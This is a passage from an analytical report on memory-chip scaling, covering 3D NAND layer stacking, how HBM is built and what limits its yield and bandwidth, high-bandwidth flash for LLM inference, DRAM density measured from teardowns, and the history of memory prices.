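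Flash suits this method because its array repeats one simple cell, and the cells share their wires. Logic is much less regular. In *Breaking the Myth of Four-Tier Stacked Transistors for Logic*, Jin, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated standard cells with four tiers of transistors and compared them with two-tier cells. The four-tier design cut the effective cell height by 40%, but it shrank a complete small processor core by only 12.8% and made it 10.9% slower at the same power. The buried transistors needed long, resistive connections, and many cells couldn't use all four tiers. An offset arrangement made a simple test circuit 3.1% faster than the two-tier version, but would be harder to manufacture. SRAM cells shrank by 31.4%, although they also became slower. Stacking is therefore an easier way to increase density in memory than in logic.

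### Layer counts up to 2026

The 3D flash of 2014 had 24 layers by one count and 32 by another. By 2022 the tallest chips had 238. Starting from 24, that is growth of about 33% a year, and the Japanese flash maker Kioxia extended the trend to predict 1,000 layers by 2027, according to TrendForce. At that rate, chips would have about 745 layers in 2026, but Samsung's tenth-generation flash, V10, is the first to pass 400. Layer counts have grown by only about 15% a year since 2022.

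Other plans have slipped too. SK hynix aimed for about 400 layers in its next chip but settled for 375 because taller stacks were too complex to make, according to Korean press reports cited by TrendForce. Samsung planned to start mass production of V10 in the second half of 2026, but by May it had hardly begun ordering equipment.

| Chip | Layers | Decks (sections etched separately) | Density with three bits per cell |
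|---|---|---|---|
| Micron G9 | 276 | 2 | About 21 Gb/mm² |
| SK hynix V9 | 321 | 3 | 21 Gb/mm² |
| Kioxia and Sandisk BiCS10 | 332 | 3 | 29 Gb/mm² |
| Samsung V10 | Over 400 | 3 | 28 Gb/mm² |

Most of these figures come from SemiAnalysis, and Samsung's density is from Tom's Hardware's *Samsung unveils 10th Gen V-NAND*. Layer count is a poor guide to density. BiCS10 stores slightly more per square millimetre than V10 with far fewer layers, because density also depends on how closely the holes are spaced and where the control circuits sit. Samsung and Kioxia build those circuits on a separate wafer and bond it to the cells, which frees space on the memory chip but adds a second piece of silicon. TrendForce reports that V10 is about 58% denser than the 286-layer V9, so most of the gain came from the extra layers.

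### What height costs

The holes in a tall stack are more than 50 times as deep as they are wide, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Cryogenic Etch*, and in the tallest stacks the ratio approaches 100:1, like that of a DRAM capacitor. Deep holes tend to tilt and to narrow towards the bottom, so the lowest cells differ from the highest ones. Etching is also slow. Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of etching machines, developed a faster, low-temperature process that cuts 10 µm deep in 33 minutes, according to TechPowerUp's *Tokyo Electron Develops Memory Channel Hole Etching for 400+ Layer 3D NAND* (2023). Even with this process, a chamber that treats one wafer at a time would finish fewer than two an hour.

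SemiAnalysis put the depth limit for a single etch at 6 to 7 µm. Each layer is at least 40 nm thick, so one etch can pass through at most 175 layers. Manufacturers get past the limit by building the chip in sections called decks. They deposit and etch one deck, then deposit the next on top and etch again, lining up the new holes with the old ones. The wordlines beside each joint between decks are dummies that store no data, as *Investigation of Erase Cycling Induced Joint Dummy Cell Disturbance* explains.

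Building chips in decks weakens the economic case for adding layers. Samsung's V9 has two decks of 143 layers and V10 has three of about 145, so nearly all the extra height came from repeating the deep etch. Because the cost of that etch now recurs every 140 layers or so, it moves in the cost model from F, which is spread over more layers as chips get taller, to v, which is not. SemiAnalysis accordingly expects Micron's 276-layer chip to be substantially cheaper to make than SK hynix's 321-layer chip of similar density. That estimate assumes Micron uses two decks, but TechInsights' *NAND Technology Roadmap* lists three.

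Thinner layers would fit more cells into each etch. But a thinner wordline has higher resistance, which slows the chip. Manufacturers are therefore replacing tungsten wordlines with molybdenum, and some researchers are trying ruthenium. The insulation between wordlines also gets thinner, and writing a cell takes more than 20 V. *Vertical NAND in a Ferroelectric-driven Paradigm Shift* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a wordline and its insulation now measure about 40 nm together, and that further thinning leads to electrical breakdown. According to the same paper, manufacturers can't just make the stack taller, because it would no longer suit later packaging steps. imec's *NAND flash, industry’s primary storage technology* projects 1,000 layers by 2030 in a stack about 30 µm high, which leaves only 30 nm for each layer.

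Kim and colleagues propose adding ferroelectric materials, which keep an electric polarisation without power and would let the chip write at lower voltages. Several of them work at Samsung, and they concede that the narrow range of voltages available for storing data and variation between devices are still obstacles to making products.

In the nearer term, flash makers can build two arrays on separate wafers and bond them. Kioxia and Sandisk have joined two 218-layer arrays, and Samsung plans to join two of 450 layers, according to Wccftech's *Samsung bonds two 450-layer NAND cells into one chip*. Bonding could reach 900 layers or more without a deeper etch. But the second wafer needs its own lithography, deposition and etching, so both F and v × L double along with the number of bits, and the cost per bit stays about the same. The remaining savings come from sharing control circuits and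 packaging. Bonding therefore brings the economics of flash closer to those of HBM.

### More bits in each cell

A manufacturer can also store more bits per cell by distinguishing more levels of trapped charge. A cell with n bits needs 2ⁿ levels. Going from three bits to four stores a third more data but doubles the number of levels from 8 to 16 within roughly the same range of voltages. A fifth bit stores only a quarter more data and doubles the levels again, to 32.

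In practice, the gain from storing more bits per cell has been shrinking. Samsung's four-bit flash was 40% denser than its three-bit flash in the seventh generation but only 20% denser in the ninth, because the four-bit cell couldn't shrink as far. Solidigm, an American flash maker owned by SK hynix, developed a 192-layer chip with five bits per cell, which SemiAnalysis says failed because it cost too much. SK hynix has tried splitting each cell into two halves that hold three bits each, so each half needs 8 levels instead of the 64 that an unsplit cell would need to hold six bits. Researchers have stored seven bits per cell at cryogenic temperatures, where there is less noise, though few buyers could cool their storage that far.

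Despite these obstacles, Ma and Patterson expect flash capacity to keep doubling every three years, far faster than DRAM capacity. But the cheapest way to increase it, adding layers within a single etch, is nearly exhausted, so future gains in density will probably reduce the cost per bit by less than past ones did.

### How manufacturers build HBM

In HBM, stacking starts after the manufacturer has made the DRAM chips. The vertical wires are through-silicon vias (TSVs), metal-filled holes that run through each chip. The manufacturer etches the holes into the wafer, fills them by plating, attaches the wafer to a temporary carrier and grinds down the back to expose the metal. It then adds tiny solder bumps to both sides. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) identifies the equipment for these steps as the main bottleneck when a factory switches from ordinary DRAM to HBM,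 so the industry measures HBM capacity by how many wafers it can give TSVs.

Because the vias take up room, SK hynix's HBM3 stores only 0.16 Gb/mm², compared with 0.296 Gb/mm² for its DDR4, according to Patel and colleagues. Stacking HBM puts more bits above each square millimetre of the package but reduces the number of bits per square millimetre of silicon.

Many of the vias carry power rather than data. Refreshing the cells draws a lot of current, which reaches the top chips through all the chips below. For HBM3E, SK hynix shrank the circuits around the cells and fitted almost six times as many vias, which cut the voltage lost on the way up by up to 75%.

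The lowest chip in the stack, the base die, passes signals between the DRAM chips and the processor. Samsung proposes making it in an advanced logic process and moving the memory controller and some computing onto it, according to Fireside Alpha's *Hot Chips ’26* (2026). Ma and Patterson estimate that computing on the base die would cut power two- to threefold, because data would travel a shorter distance, but would not increase bandwidth as long as the DRAM interface stayed the same.

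Manufacturers join the chips in two main ways. SK hynix melts the solder in all the layers at once and then fills the gaps with moulding compound. Samsung and Micron put an insulating film between the chips and apply heat and pressure to one layer at a time. According to Patel and colleagues, SK hynix's method is faster and removes heat better.

Solder bumps also take up height, which is limited because the stack has to be as tall as the processor beside it. The standards body JEDEC used to allow 720 µm, which 12 layers nearly filled. It raised the limit to 775 µm, the thickness of an ordinary wafer, to make room for 16 layers. With 16 DRAM chips and a base die, that leaves an average of about 46 µm per chip, including the bumps below it. Adding more layers would require thicker logic wafers, thinner chips or no bumps.

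Hybrid bonding removes the bumps by joining the copper contacts of two chips directly. Flash makers already use it to join a wafer of cells to a wafer of circuits. In HBM it would have to join separate chips, one at a time, up to 16 times, and Patel and colleagues say that getting an acceptable yield is extremely difficult even with two layers. In 2025 they reported that memory makers had postponed hybrid bonding from HBM4 to HBM4E. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, SK hynix nonetheless described hybrid bonding and heat-conducting blocks as its approach to stacks that are becoming faster, taller and hotter.

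### The yield of a stack

Every joint in a stack has to work. If each layer goes on successfully 99% of the time, and failures are independent, a stack of n layers works with probability 0.99ⁿ.

| DRAM layers | Stacks that work | DRAM chips used per working stack | Extra silicon per usable bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92% | 8.7 | 8% |
| 12 | 89% | 13.5 | 13% |
| 16 | 85% | 18.8 | 17% |

Patel and colleagues give a slightly lower figure of 87% for 12 layers. They also warn that small misalignments add up, so layers near the top are more likely to fail than the formula assumes. To get the same yield from 16 layers as from 8, a manufacturer would have to raise the success rate per layer from 99% to 99.5%.

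Adding layers lowers the cost per bit in flash, but tends to raise it in HBM unless bonding improves. A taller HBM stack spreads the cost of one base die over more bits, but each layer adds the full cost of a DRAM chip, the TSV processing and a bond, and increases the risk of losing the whole stack. Improvements in DRAM density still reduce the cost per bit, but they have slowed.

Even after a stack works, a memory chip that fails can ruin a very expensive product, because the processor and its HBM stacks share a package. Raghu Sreeramaneni of Micron said at Hot Chips that a package with two large GPU chips and eight 12-layer stacks contains about eight times as much memory silicon as GPU silicon. Such a package has 96 DRAM chips, so for 99% of packages to have no failed DRAM chip, only about 1 chip in 10,000 may fail. Patel and colleagues report from data-centre operators' figures that HBM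 is already the most common cause of GPU failures.

### Where HBM bandwidth comes from

The bandwidth of a stack is the number of data lines, or pins, times the data rate of each line. Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. An HBM3E stack with 1,024 pins at 9.6 Gb/s delivers

1,024 × 9.6 ÷ 8 = 1,229 GB/s, or about 1.2 TB/s

and an HBM4 stack with 2,048 pins at 8 Gb/s delivers

2,048 × 8 ÷ 8 = 2,048 GB/s, or about 2 TB/s

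HBM4 is thus 67% faster although each line is slower. Ma and Patterson's figure of 1,638 GB/s for an HBM4 stack assumes 6.4 Gb/s per pin. They also list the maximum values for each generation:

| Generation | Year | Pins | Gb/s per pin | Bandwidth per stack | Layers | Capacity per stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1,024 | 1.0 | 128 GB/s | 4 | 4 GB |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 GB/s | 12 | 24 GB |
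| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 GB/s | 12 | 24 GB |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 9.8 | 1,254 GB/s | 16 | 48 GB |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 8.0 | 2,048 GB/s | 16 | 64 GB |

The bandwidth and capacity of an HBM stack both rose 16-fold between 2013 and 2026. Bandwidth rose because stacks now have twice as many data lines, each eight times faster. This did not depend directly on smaller DRAM cells, so bandwidth could grow quickly while DRAM density stagnated. Capacity rose because stacks have four times as many layers and each chip holds four times as many bits. Half of the doublings in capacity therefore came from adding layers, which is now running into limits of height, heat and yield.

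The space along a processor's edges limits how many stacks it can use. Each stack needs more than a thousand fine wires, too many for a circuit board, so manufacturers connect the processor to the stacks beside it through an interposer, a base with much denser wiring. Patel and colleagues note that HBM can use only two of the processor's four edges, because the other two carry the connections to the rest of the system.

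The number of multipliers on a chip grows with its area, but the room for memory stacks beside it grows only with the length of its edges. Doubling the area of a square chip lengthens each edge by only 41%. Nvidia's H100 has one large compute chip and five memory stacks. The Blackwell B100 has two compute chips but eight stacks, or four for each, and its successor Rubin also has eight. Designers can raise the bandwidth of each stack, as HBM4 does by doubling the pins, or they can stack memory directly on the processor so that connections use the whole surface. Ma and Patterson consider the second approach promising for language models but point out that it is harder to cool. They mention running the logic more slowly as one remedy, which does little harm when memory already limits the program's speed.

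### The trade ratio

The trade ratio is the number of bits of ordinary DRAM that a manufacturer gives up to make one bit of HBM. Micron's ratio is roughly three, according to *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring* (Sharma, 2026). Much of this comes from HBM's lower density. SK hynix's HBM3 needs 1.85 times as much silicon per bit as its DDR4, and in the example above stacking 12 layers wastes another 13%, which gives a ratio of about 2.1. The rest probably comes mostly from lower yields on the DRAM wafers, which Patel and colleagues consider a bigger problem than stacking. This breakdown is rough because it combines figures from different companies and generations.

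The higher the ratio, the more HBM production reduces the total supply of memory. Suppose a manufacturer moves 20% of its wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM. With a ratio of three, those wafers yield a third as many bits as before, so total output falls by 20% × (1 − 1/3), or about 13%. Demand for accelerators can therefore cause a shortage of memory for phones and laptops even if factories process the same number of wafers.

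HBM4 is likely to raise the ratio. Going from 12 to 16 layers at 99% yield per layer would increase it from 3 to about 3.1, and if the wider interface also made each chip 10% larger, the ratio would reach 3.4. Better yields could offset this, but memory makers keep their yields secret, so outsiders can't tell which effect is stronger.

### High-bandwidth flash

High-bandwidth flash (HBF), which Saxena and colleagues simulated, combines both kinds of stacking. Its 3D flash chips are stacked on a base die and connected by TSVs. Sandisk proposed HBF in 2025 and is now developing it with SK hynix. Their first specification allows up to 512 GB per stack, eight times the maximum for HBM4, and has three speed grades from about 0.4 to 3.0 TB/s, according to TechRadar's *SK Hynix and SanDisk reveal first specs for High Bandwidth Flash* (2026). Google and the chip designer Tenstorrent have joined the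 consortium, but Nvidia is not among the named members. Samples of the first AI devices using HBF should appear in early 2027.

The main attraction of high-bandwidth flash (HBF) is capacity. Meta's language model Llama 4 Maverick takes up 746 GB, while a GPU with HBM4 holds 288 GB. In *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference*, Son, Park and colleagues (2026) simulated GPUs with all eight HBM stacks replaced by HBF, giving each GPU 4,096 GB. Running Maverick or Llama 3 405B took at least four GPUs with HBM but only one with HBF. With eight GPUs, the HBF version handled 1.7 to 5.3 times as many requests at once while producing each token within 0.1 seconds.

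These results assume a read speed of 1.6 TB/s per stack. Kioxia's fast flash reaches only 262 GB/s with 16 chips, and Samsung's reaches 87 GB/s. When Son and colleagues instead assumed 0.35 TB/s, which they projected from existing products, the HBF system often handled fewer requests than the HBM one. It had plenty of memory capacity for more requests but couldn't read the data fast enough.

Even at full speed, HBF has little bandwidth for its capacity. Reading all 512 GB at 1.6 TB/s takes 0.32 seconds, so a conventional model that filled the stack could produce only about three tokens per second for each user. HBF better suits mixture-of-experts models such as Maverick, which divide part of the network into many "experts" and use only a few for each token. It would help programs limited by memory capacity much more than those limited by bandwidth.

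Latency also limits HBF. Each read takes 1 to 30 µs, according to *Beyond Capacity* (2026). Fetching pages in advance can hide most of this delay for model weights, as in simulations by Saxena and colleagues, but not when a program reads small pieces in an unpredictable order. Writing takes around 100 µs, and in Son and colleagues' model HBF writes a hundred times more slowly than it reads. Slow writes make HBF unsuitable for training, which constantly changes the weights.

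Estimates of HBF's power use also differ widely. Ma and Patterson give less than 80 W per stack, twice the figure for HBM4, while *HBF Sucks?* (2026) cites a design with an assumed power of about 160 W per stack. Six such stacks would use up to 960 W, possibly more than the processor, and the heat would make the flash wear out faster.

Wear matters most for the KV cache, the intermediate results that a language model saves for each token to avoid recomputing them. Weights stay the same while a model serves users, but the accelerator adds to the KV cache with every token. Son and colleagues found that storing the cache in HBF would in most cases need far more than 100,000 write cycles per cell over three years, which is more than flash with one bit per cell is guaranteed to withstand. By contrast, *FlashAccel* (2026) concludes that the flash easily lasts five years even in its busiest case,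 where each GPU writes 988 MB of KV cache per second to 1,152 GB of flash.

The two studies disagree less than it seems. *FlashAccel*'s figures imply about 130,000 write cycles per cell over five years, and its conclusion depends on flash rated for a million. Flash rated for 100,000 would wear out in less than four years under the same load, even if the writes were spread evenly. Putting only weights in HBF avoids the problem but leaves the KV cache, which grows with the number of users and the length of their conversations, in scarce HBM. Wearing out the flash would be expensive because HBF shares a package with the GPU. *Lachesis* (2026) notes that an operator can't replace a worn-out stack on its own.

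## What density measurements of finished chips show

Measurements of finished chips suggest that DRAM density grew three- to fourfold in the decade to 2024, not far behind logic. This is a milder slowdown than Patel and colleagues reported in 2024. They wrote that DRAM density had only doubled in the past decade, after growing more than a hundredfold per decade at its peak. SRAM density growth has slowed more than DRAM's, while NAND flash density has grown much faster than either.

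### Teardowns, conference papers and company claims

Most public figures for DRAM density come from teardowns. A company such as TechInsights buys a phone or a memory module, opens the package, photographs the chip, measures its area, and divides the chip's capacity by that area. Analysts also cut through the chip and measure the spacing of its wires under an electron microscope. The main strength of teardowns is that they measure chips customers can buy.

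Even so, small differences in method affect the density figures. TechInsights measures one SK hynix chip at 52.61 mm² inside the protective seal around its circuits and at 53.27 mm² including the edge. Units cause a larger discrepancy. *Memory Technology Trends & Outlook* (Choe, 2025) lists 16-gigabit chips at 447 Mb/mm² for Samsung, 431 for SK hynix and 435 for Micron. The Samsung and SK hynix figures match the paper's chip areas only if 16 Gb is counted as 16,384 Mb, and the Micron figure only if it is counted as 16,000 Mb. Using 16,000 Mb for all three gives 436 for Samsung, 421 for SK hynix and 435 for Micron, so Samsung's lead over Micron almost disappears. The DRAM densities below count 1 Gb as 1,000 Mb wherever the chip's area is public.

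Manufacturers also publish densities in papers for the International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC), but they choose what to disclose. Samsung gave no density for its experimental 4F² chip, and SK hynix did not state the area of its newest phone memory, according to *ISSCC 2026* (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026). Some of the chips described are prototypes that never go on sale in the same form.

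Company announcements usually give density only as a ratio to an earlier product. Micron said its 1-beta process raised the density of a 16 Gb chip by 35% over 1-alpha, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron Unveils 1β (1-beta) DRAM Process Node, LPDDR5X-8500 Memory*. Semiconductor Engineering's *Micron D1α, The Most Advanced Node Yet On DRAM* gives 0.315 Gb/mm² for a 1-alpha chip, so Choe's 0.435 for 1-beta is an increase of 38%. The two chips differ in capacity, but the measurements broadly support Micron's claim. For the next process, 1-gamma, Micron claims over 30% more bits per wafer, which isn't quite the same as density because smaller chips also waste less of the wafer's round edge.

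### Cells, chips and node names

The company with the smallest DRAM cell does not necessarily make the densest chip, because cells cover only part of the chip. Choe measured Samsung's cell at 0.00123 µm² and Micron's at 0.00133 µm², which is 8% larger, yet the two chips are almost the same size. Cells cover about 62% of Micron's chip and 58% of Samsung's, and the rest holds sense amplifiers, drivers, data paths and other circuits.

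Feature sizes are an even less reliable guide. Choe gives Samsung's as 12.5 nm, at which a 6F² cell would cover about 940 nm². The measured wordline and bitline spacings are 32.6 and 37.6 nm, so the real cell covers about 1,230 nm². Calculating this chip's density from the feature size alone would overstate it by about 30%.

DRAM makers named their recent nodes 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c, and Micron writes the last three with Greek letters. Chips with the same node name can have quite different densities. Measured 1z chips range from about 0.24 to 0.30 Gb/mm². Density varies more between types of memory, because faster types need more circuitry around the cells. Ahmad and colleagues report a density of 0.309 Gb/mm² for graphics memory (GDDR7) on Samsung's 1b process, about 70% of the density of phone memory on 1b.

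A newer product can be less dense than its predecessor. Samsung's prototype of LPDDR6, the next phone memory standard, stores 0.360 Gb/mm², about 17% less than the 1b version of the older standard. Ahmad and colleagues believe that Samsung also made the prototype on 1b. A second set of control circuits takes up about 5% of the chip's area, and the rest of the gap is unexplained.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes roughly three times as much wafer area per bit as DDR5, and this "trade ratio" is growing with each generation, according to Micron's Raghu Sreeramaneni in Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* (2026). If DDR5 density doubled while the ratio rose from 2.5 to 3, HBM density would rise by only 67%. Measurements of DDR5 and phone memory therefore probably overstate progress in the memory that AI accelerators use.

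### How far DRAM has slowed

Claims about density growth cover different periods, so they are easier to compare as annual rates. Density that doubles in ten years grows by 2^(1/10) − 1, or about 7% a year. Density that rises a hundredfold in a decade grows by 58% a year. Patel and colleagues give a rate of 30 to 40% every two years for logic, which is 14 to 18% a year.

The table below lists public figures for DRAM by node. Each year is approximately when chips of that generation were reaching customers.

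| Node | Year | Density (Gb/mm²) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2y class | 2014 | 0.10 (CXMT DDR4, an equivalent) | Choe |
| 1x | 2017 | 0.17 (Micron DDR4), 0.19 (Samsung and SK hynix phone memory) | Choe |
| 1y | 2019 | 0.21 (Micron DDR4), 0.21 (SK hynix DDR5), 0.24 (Samsung phone memory) | Choe, TechInsights |
| 1z | 2020 | 0.24 (Micron DDR5), 0.25 (Micron DDR4), 0.30 (Samsung and SK hynix DDR4) | Semiconductor Engineering, TechInsights |
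| 1a | 2021 | 0.30 (SK hynix DDR5), 0.32 (Micron), 0.34 (phone memory) | TechInsights, Semiconductor Engineering, Ahmad and colleagues |
| 1b | 2023 | 0.42 (SK hynix DDR5), 0.44 (Samsung and Micron phone memory) | Choe |
| 1c | 2026 | About 0.57 (estimate) | Ahmad and colleagues, Micron |

The 2014 entry is indirect because it uses CXMT's first chip, which was made later but which Choe matches to the 2y generation that the three big companies were making around 2014. His matching seems sound where it can be checked. He places CXMT's latest process level with 1z, and a 16 Gb DDR5 chip made on that process measures 66.99 mm², against 66.26 mm² for Micron's 1z chip in TechInsights' *Industry-leading DDR5 Technology*.

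Density rose 4.3-fold from 2y to 1b by 2023, and 1b was still the best process on sale in 2024. The increase from 2014 to 2024 therefore averaged 16% a year. The best chips of 2014 may already have been one generation ahead of 2y. If so, their density would be about 0.14 Gb/mm², the geometric mean of 2y and 1x, and the increase would be 3.2-fold, or 12% a year. Both rates are well above the 7% a year implied by a doubling over the decade.

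The evidence for recent years doesn't depend on CXMT. SK hynix's 16 Gb DDR5 chip shrank from 75.21 mm² on 1y to 52.61 mm² on 1a, according to TechInsights' *SK Hynix D1a EUV 16 Gb DDR5 DRAM Transistor Characteristics*, and then to 37.98 mm² on 1b. The capacity stayed the same while the area halved, so density doubled. Density figures from the analyst Kurnal Insights, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Memory chips are now more expensive than compute chips*, also double between 1y and 1b, from 0.219 to 0.436 Gb/mm². The Galaxy S10 phones of 2019 contained 1y memory, and TechInsights' *Micron D1β LPDDR5X DRAM Transistor Characterization Report* identifies 1-beta (1b) memory in the iPhone 15 Pro of 2023. The doubling therefore took four or five years, a gain of 15 to 19% a year.

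Patel and colleagues' figure may be so low partly because capacity per chip has stalled while density has not. They point out that 16 Gb chips had been available in volume for eight years and were still the most common size, but the SK hynix series shows that a chip of that capacity can lose half its area. They may also have compared the best chips at the start of the period with ordinary ones at the end. Samsung was still using 1a for its HBM in 2024, and going from 1x to 1a raises density by only 60 to 80%, which is close to the doubling they report.

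The peak they describe may also be too high. They say that density and capacity per chip both doubled every 18 months, or grew about 58% a year. Flamm's account of the same era separates the two. Halving the area of each element every three years raises density by 26% a year. Larger chips and better cell layouts supplied the rest of the growth in capacity, and of these two, only better layouts increased density. Growth in DRAM density therefore probably slowed from somewhere between 26% and 58% a year to about 15%, a much smaller fall than from 58% to 7%.

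Choe's feature sizes fall from 23.8 nm in the 2y class to 12.5 nm in 1b, which is a halving in nearly ten years if the two are nine years apart. ALLPCB, a circuit-board supplier whose website is a weak source for this, is too optimistic in putting the halving time of node sizes at about seven years. At that rate, density would grow by 22% a year if cells shrank equally in both directions. ALLPCB argues that DRAM has shrunk at an almost constant exponential rate for 25 years and looks stalled only on charts with a linear scale.

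Forecasts that DRAM cells would stop shrinking have also been wrong so far. Around the time of the Galaxy S10, Choe suggested that 14 nm would probably be the last DRAM node unless the transistor, the capacitor or the basic cell changed. Six years later, he measured cells at 12.5 to 13.1 nm that still had one transistor and one capacitor each.

The density gain in the latest generation is the least certain. TechInsights' *Quick Look at SK hynix D1c DRAM Node* (2026) and *Micron D1γ 16 Gb DDR5 DRAM* describe teardowns of the newest chips from SK hynix and Micron, but only users of its platform can see the measurements. Ahmad and colleagues estimate 0.59 Gb/mm² for SK hynix's 1c phone memory. They based this on the 33% gap between an SK hynix graphics chip and a Samsung one, so part of the gap may come from differences in design. Converted to the same units as the other figures, their estimate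 is about 0.58, and Micron's claim of 30% more bits than 1-beta gives about 0.57.

If DRAM density rose from 0.44 to 0.57 between 2023 and 2026, it grew 9% a year, but the rate is 14% if 1c is dated to 2025 instead. This is only one step, and its endpoint is an estimate, so it isn't enough to tell whether DRAM is slowing again.

Few of the chips sold in early 2026 were this dense. Chosun Biz, a Korean business newspaper, reported that 1c made up about 10% of SK hynix's production in the first quarter of 2026 and 13% in the second, compared with roughly 16% at Samsung and 19% at Micron, according to TrendForce. SK hynix's share should reach about 35% in early 2027. The density of the average bit therefore trails that of the best by a few years. A constant lag hardly affects the long-run growth rate, but it distorts any comparison between a best chip and an average one.

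### Logic, SRAM, DRAM and NAND compared

Public evidence for logic and SRAM is weaker than for DRAM. The logic rate is an estimate by Patel and colleagues. The SRAM rates come from per-node gains that Gopi Ranganathan of Cadence gave to Semiconductor Engineering, which the table converts to yearly rates by assuming two years per node. The flash figures come from conference papers, and AnandTech's *Flash memory at ISSCC 2021* (2021) collects the earlier ones.

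| Technology | Period | Change in density | Growth per year | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAND, four bits per cell | 2018–2026 | 5.6 to 37.6 Gb/mm² | 27% | Conference papers: AnandTech, Ahmad and colleagues |
| Logic transistors | Recent, as of 2024 | 30–40% every two years | 14–18% | Estimate: Patel and colleagues |
| DRAM | 2014–2026 | 0.10–0.14 to 0.57 Gb/mm² | 13–16% | Teardowns, with estimates at both ends |
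| DRAM | 2019–2026 | 0.24 to 0.57 Gb/mm² | 13% | Teardown, then estimate |
| DRAM | 2023–2026 | 0.44 to 0.57 Gb/mm² | 9–14% | Teardown, then estimate |
| SRAM cells | 65 nm to 5 nm logic, up to about 2020 | 50–100% per node | 22–41% | Interview: Semiconductor Engineering |
| SRAM cells | 2 nm logic, from about 2025 | Under 15% per node | Under 7% | Interview: Semiconductor Engineering |

At 14 to 18% growth a year, logic would have become 4.8 to 7.5 times as dense over the twelve years from 2014, while DRAM became roughly 4 to 5.6 times as dense. DRAM was behind, but perhaps only slightly. Its deficit may be larger if the comparison starts in 2023, depending on the date chosen for the 1c generation of DRAM. If the comparison starts in the 1980s or early 1990s, DRAM is ahead for a while, since Patel and colleagues say that it outpaced logic at its peak.

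The comparison may also overstate logic's progress. Foundries usually quote the density of logic cells, whereas the DRAM figures cover whole chips. Processors contain a lot of SRAM, which now hardly shrinks. If SRAM takes up 30% of a processor and stays the same size while logic becomes 35% denser, the chip shrinks to 0.3 + 0.7 ÷ 1.35 = 82% of its old area, and its overall density rises by only 22%. Over two years, that is 10 to 11% a year, below most of the rates for DRAM.

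SRAM's ranking depends most on the starting year. Up to the 5 nm node, its density gains per node were close to the doubling that Flamm describes for a good node. Since then it has dropped to last place, and if each node takes three years instead of two, its latest rate of improvement would be under 5% a year. Nigel Drego of the processor company Quadric told Semiconductor Engineering that gates per square millimetre have been increasing faster than megabytes per square millimetre. For AI accelerators, slow SRAM scaling means that each new node fits more multipliers into a given area, but little more working memory to supply them with data.

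NAND and DRAM densities diverged in the mid-2010s, when flash makers began stacking cells. By 2018, a 1-terabit flash chip measured 182 mm². Its density of 5.6 Gb/mm² was about 24 times that of the best phone DRAM of 2019. In 2026, Kioxia and Sandisk's chip with four bits per cell reaches 37.6 Gb/mm², about 66 times the estimated density of 1c DRAM. Storing more bits per cell accounts for some of this lead, but even the three-bit version of the chip is about 51 times as dense as DRAM.

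Growth in flash density has slowed too, from 35% a year between 2018 and 2021 to 22% a year between 2021 and 2026. The 2021 density is 13.8 Gb/mm², from a 1-terabit, 74 mm² chip that Intel showed that year. The 2026 density is a best case, since it comes from a conference paper and Kioxia (2026) was still presenting the chip as its next generation in August. The company says the chip is up to 60% denser than its eighth-generation flash.

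### Cost, speed and research effort

Density is measured on working chips, so it is a poor guide to how many of them a wafer yields. Samsung's yields on 1c were around 50% in 2025, according to Ahmad and colleagues. If an older process fit 30% fewer bits into the same area but yielded 80%, its wafers would contain more working bits than 1c wafers. Density also has no fixed relation to price, especially in a shortage. Kurnal Insights assumed a price of $1.50 per gigabit and calculated that 1b DRAM sold for $0.65 per square millimetre, more than the estimated $0.42 that TSMC charges for processing the same area at 2 nm.

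Manufacturers often give up density to gain speed. An HBM4 chip has 256 banks, blocks of cells that can work in parallel, while a DDR5 chip has 32. According to Tom's Hardware, one HBM3E chip can deliver 256 GB per second and a DDR5 chip about 8 GB per second. HBM therefore provides about 32 times the bandwidth per chip but uses about three times the area per bit, and density measurements reflect only the extra area. Manufacturers make a smaller trade of the same kind in graphics memory.

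Density figures also don't include research spending. A company that raised density by 30% per generation on a constant research budget would have the same density record as one that had to double its budget each generation to do the same.

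## What price and cost records show

Buyers of memory benefit from higher density only if it makes each bit cheaper. Price records, which go back further than teardowns, show that DRAM price declines slowed around 2011. In most periods before then, prices fell by roughly 30 to 45% a year. During the 2010s they fell by 12 to 15% a year after inflation. Prices also swing so widely around the trend that, depending on the dates chosen, they can look flat or seem to have fallen tenfold in a decade.

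### How a matched-model index works

The chips on sale change too quickly for anyone to follow one product for decades. A matched-model price index gets around this by comparing each chip only with itself:

1. List the chips that were on sale in both of two successive quarters.
2. Divide each chip's new price by its old price.
3. Average these ratios, ideally giving more weight to chips with larger sales.
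4. Multiply the averages for successive quarters together to get a continuous index.

Suppose the price of a 4 Gb chip drops from $4 to $3 and that of an 8 Gb chip from $10 to $8. The price ratios are 0.75 and 0.80, with a geometric mean of 0.775, so the index falls from 100 to 77.5. If a 16 Gb chip goes on sale in the second quarter, it enters the average in the third, when there are two prices to compare. If the average ratio in that quarter is 0.90, the index falls to 69.7.

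The method can miss part of the gain from new products. When a new chip costs 30% less per bit, the index captures the saving only if manufacturers cut the prices of older chips to match. A hedonic index deals with this by estimating statistically how much each feature of a chip adds to its price. This helps most with processors, which differ in speed, cache size and number of cores. Memory bits are more alike, so many people track the price per gigabyte instead.

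### Memory, foundry and processor prices

Flamm assembled matched-model and official price indexes for memory chips. His DRAM figures up to 1999 use average selling prices from the consulting firm Dataquest, and the later figures in the table come from the central banks of South Korea and Japan.

| Period | DRAM, change per year | Flash, change per year | DRAM and flash together (Japan), change per year |
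|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–1980 | −46% | – | – |
| 1980–1985 | −43% | – | – |
| 1985–1990 | −25% | – | – |
| 1990–1995 | −17% | – | – |
| 1995–1999 | −46% | – | – |
| 1999–2005 | −29% | −31% (from 2001) | −24% (from 2001) |
| 2005–2011 | −38% | −27% | −29% |
| 2011–2016 | +2% | −13% | −14% |

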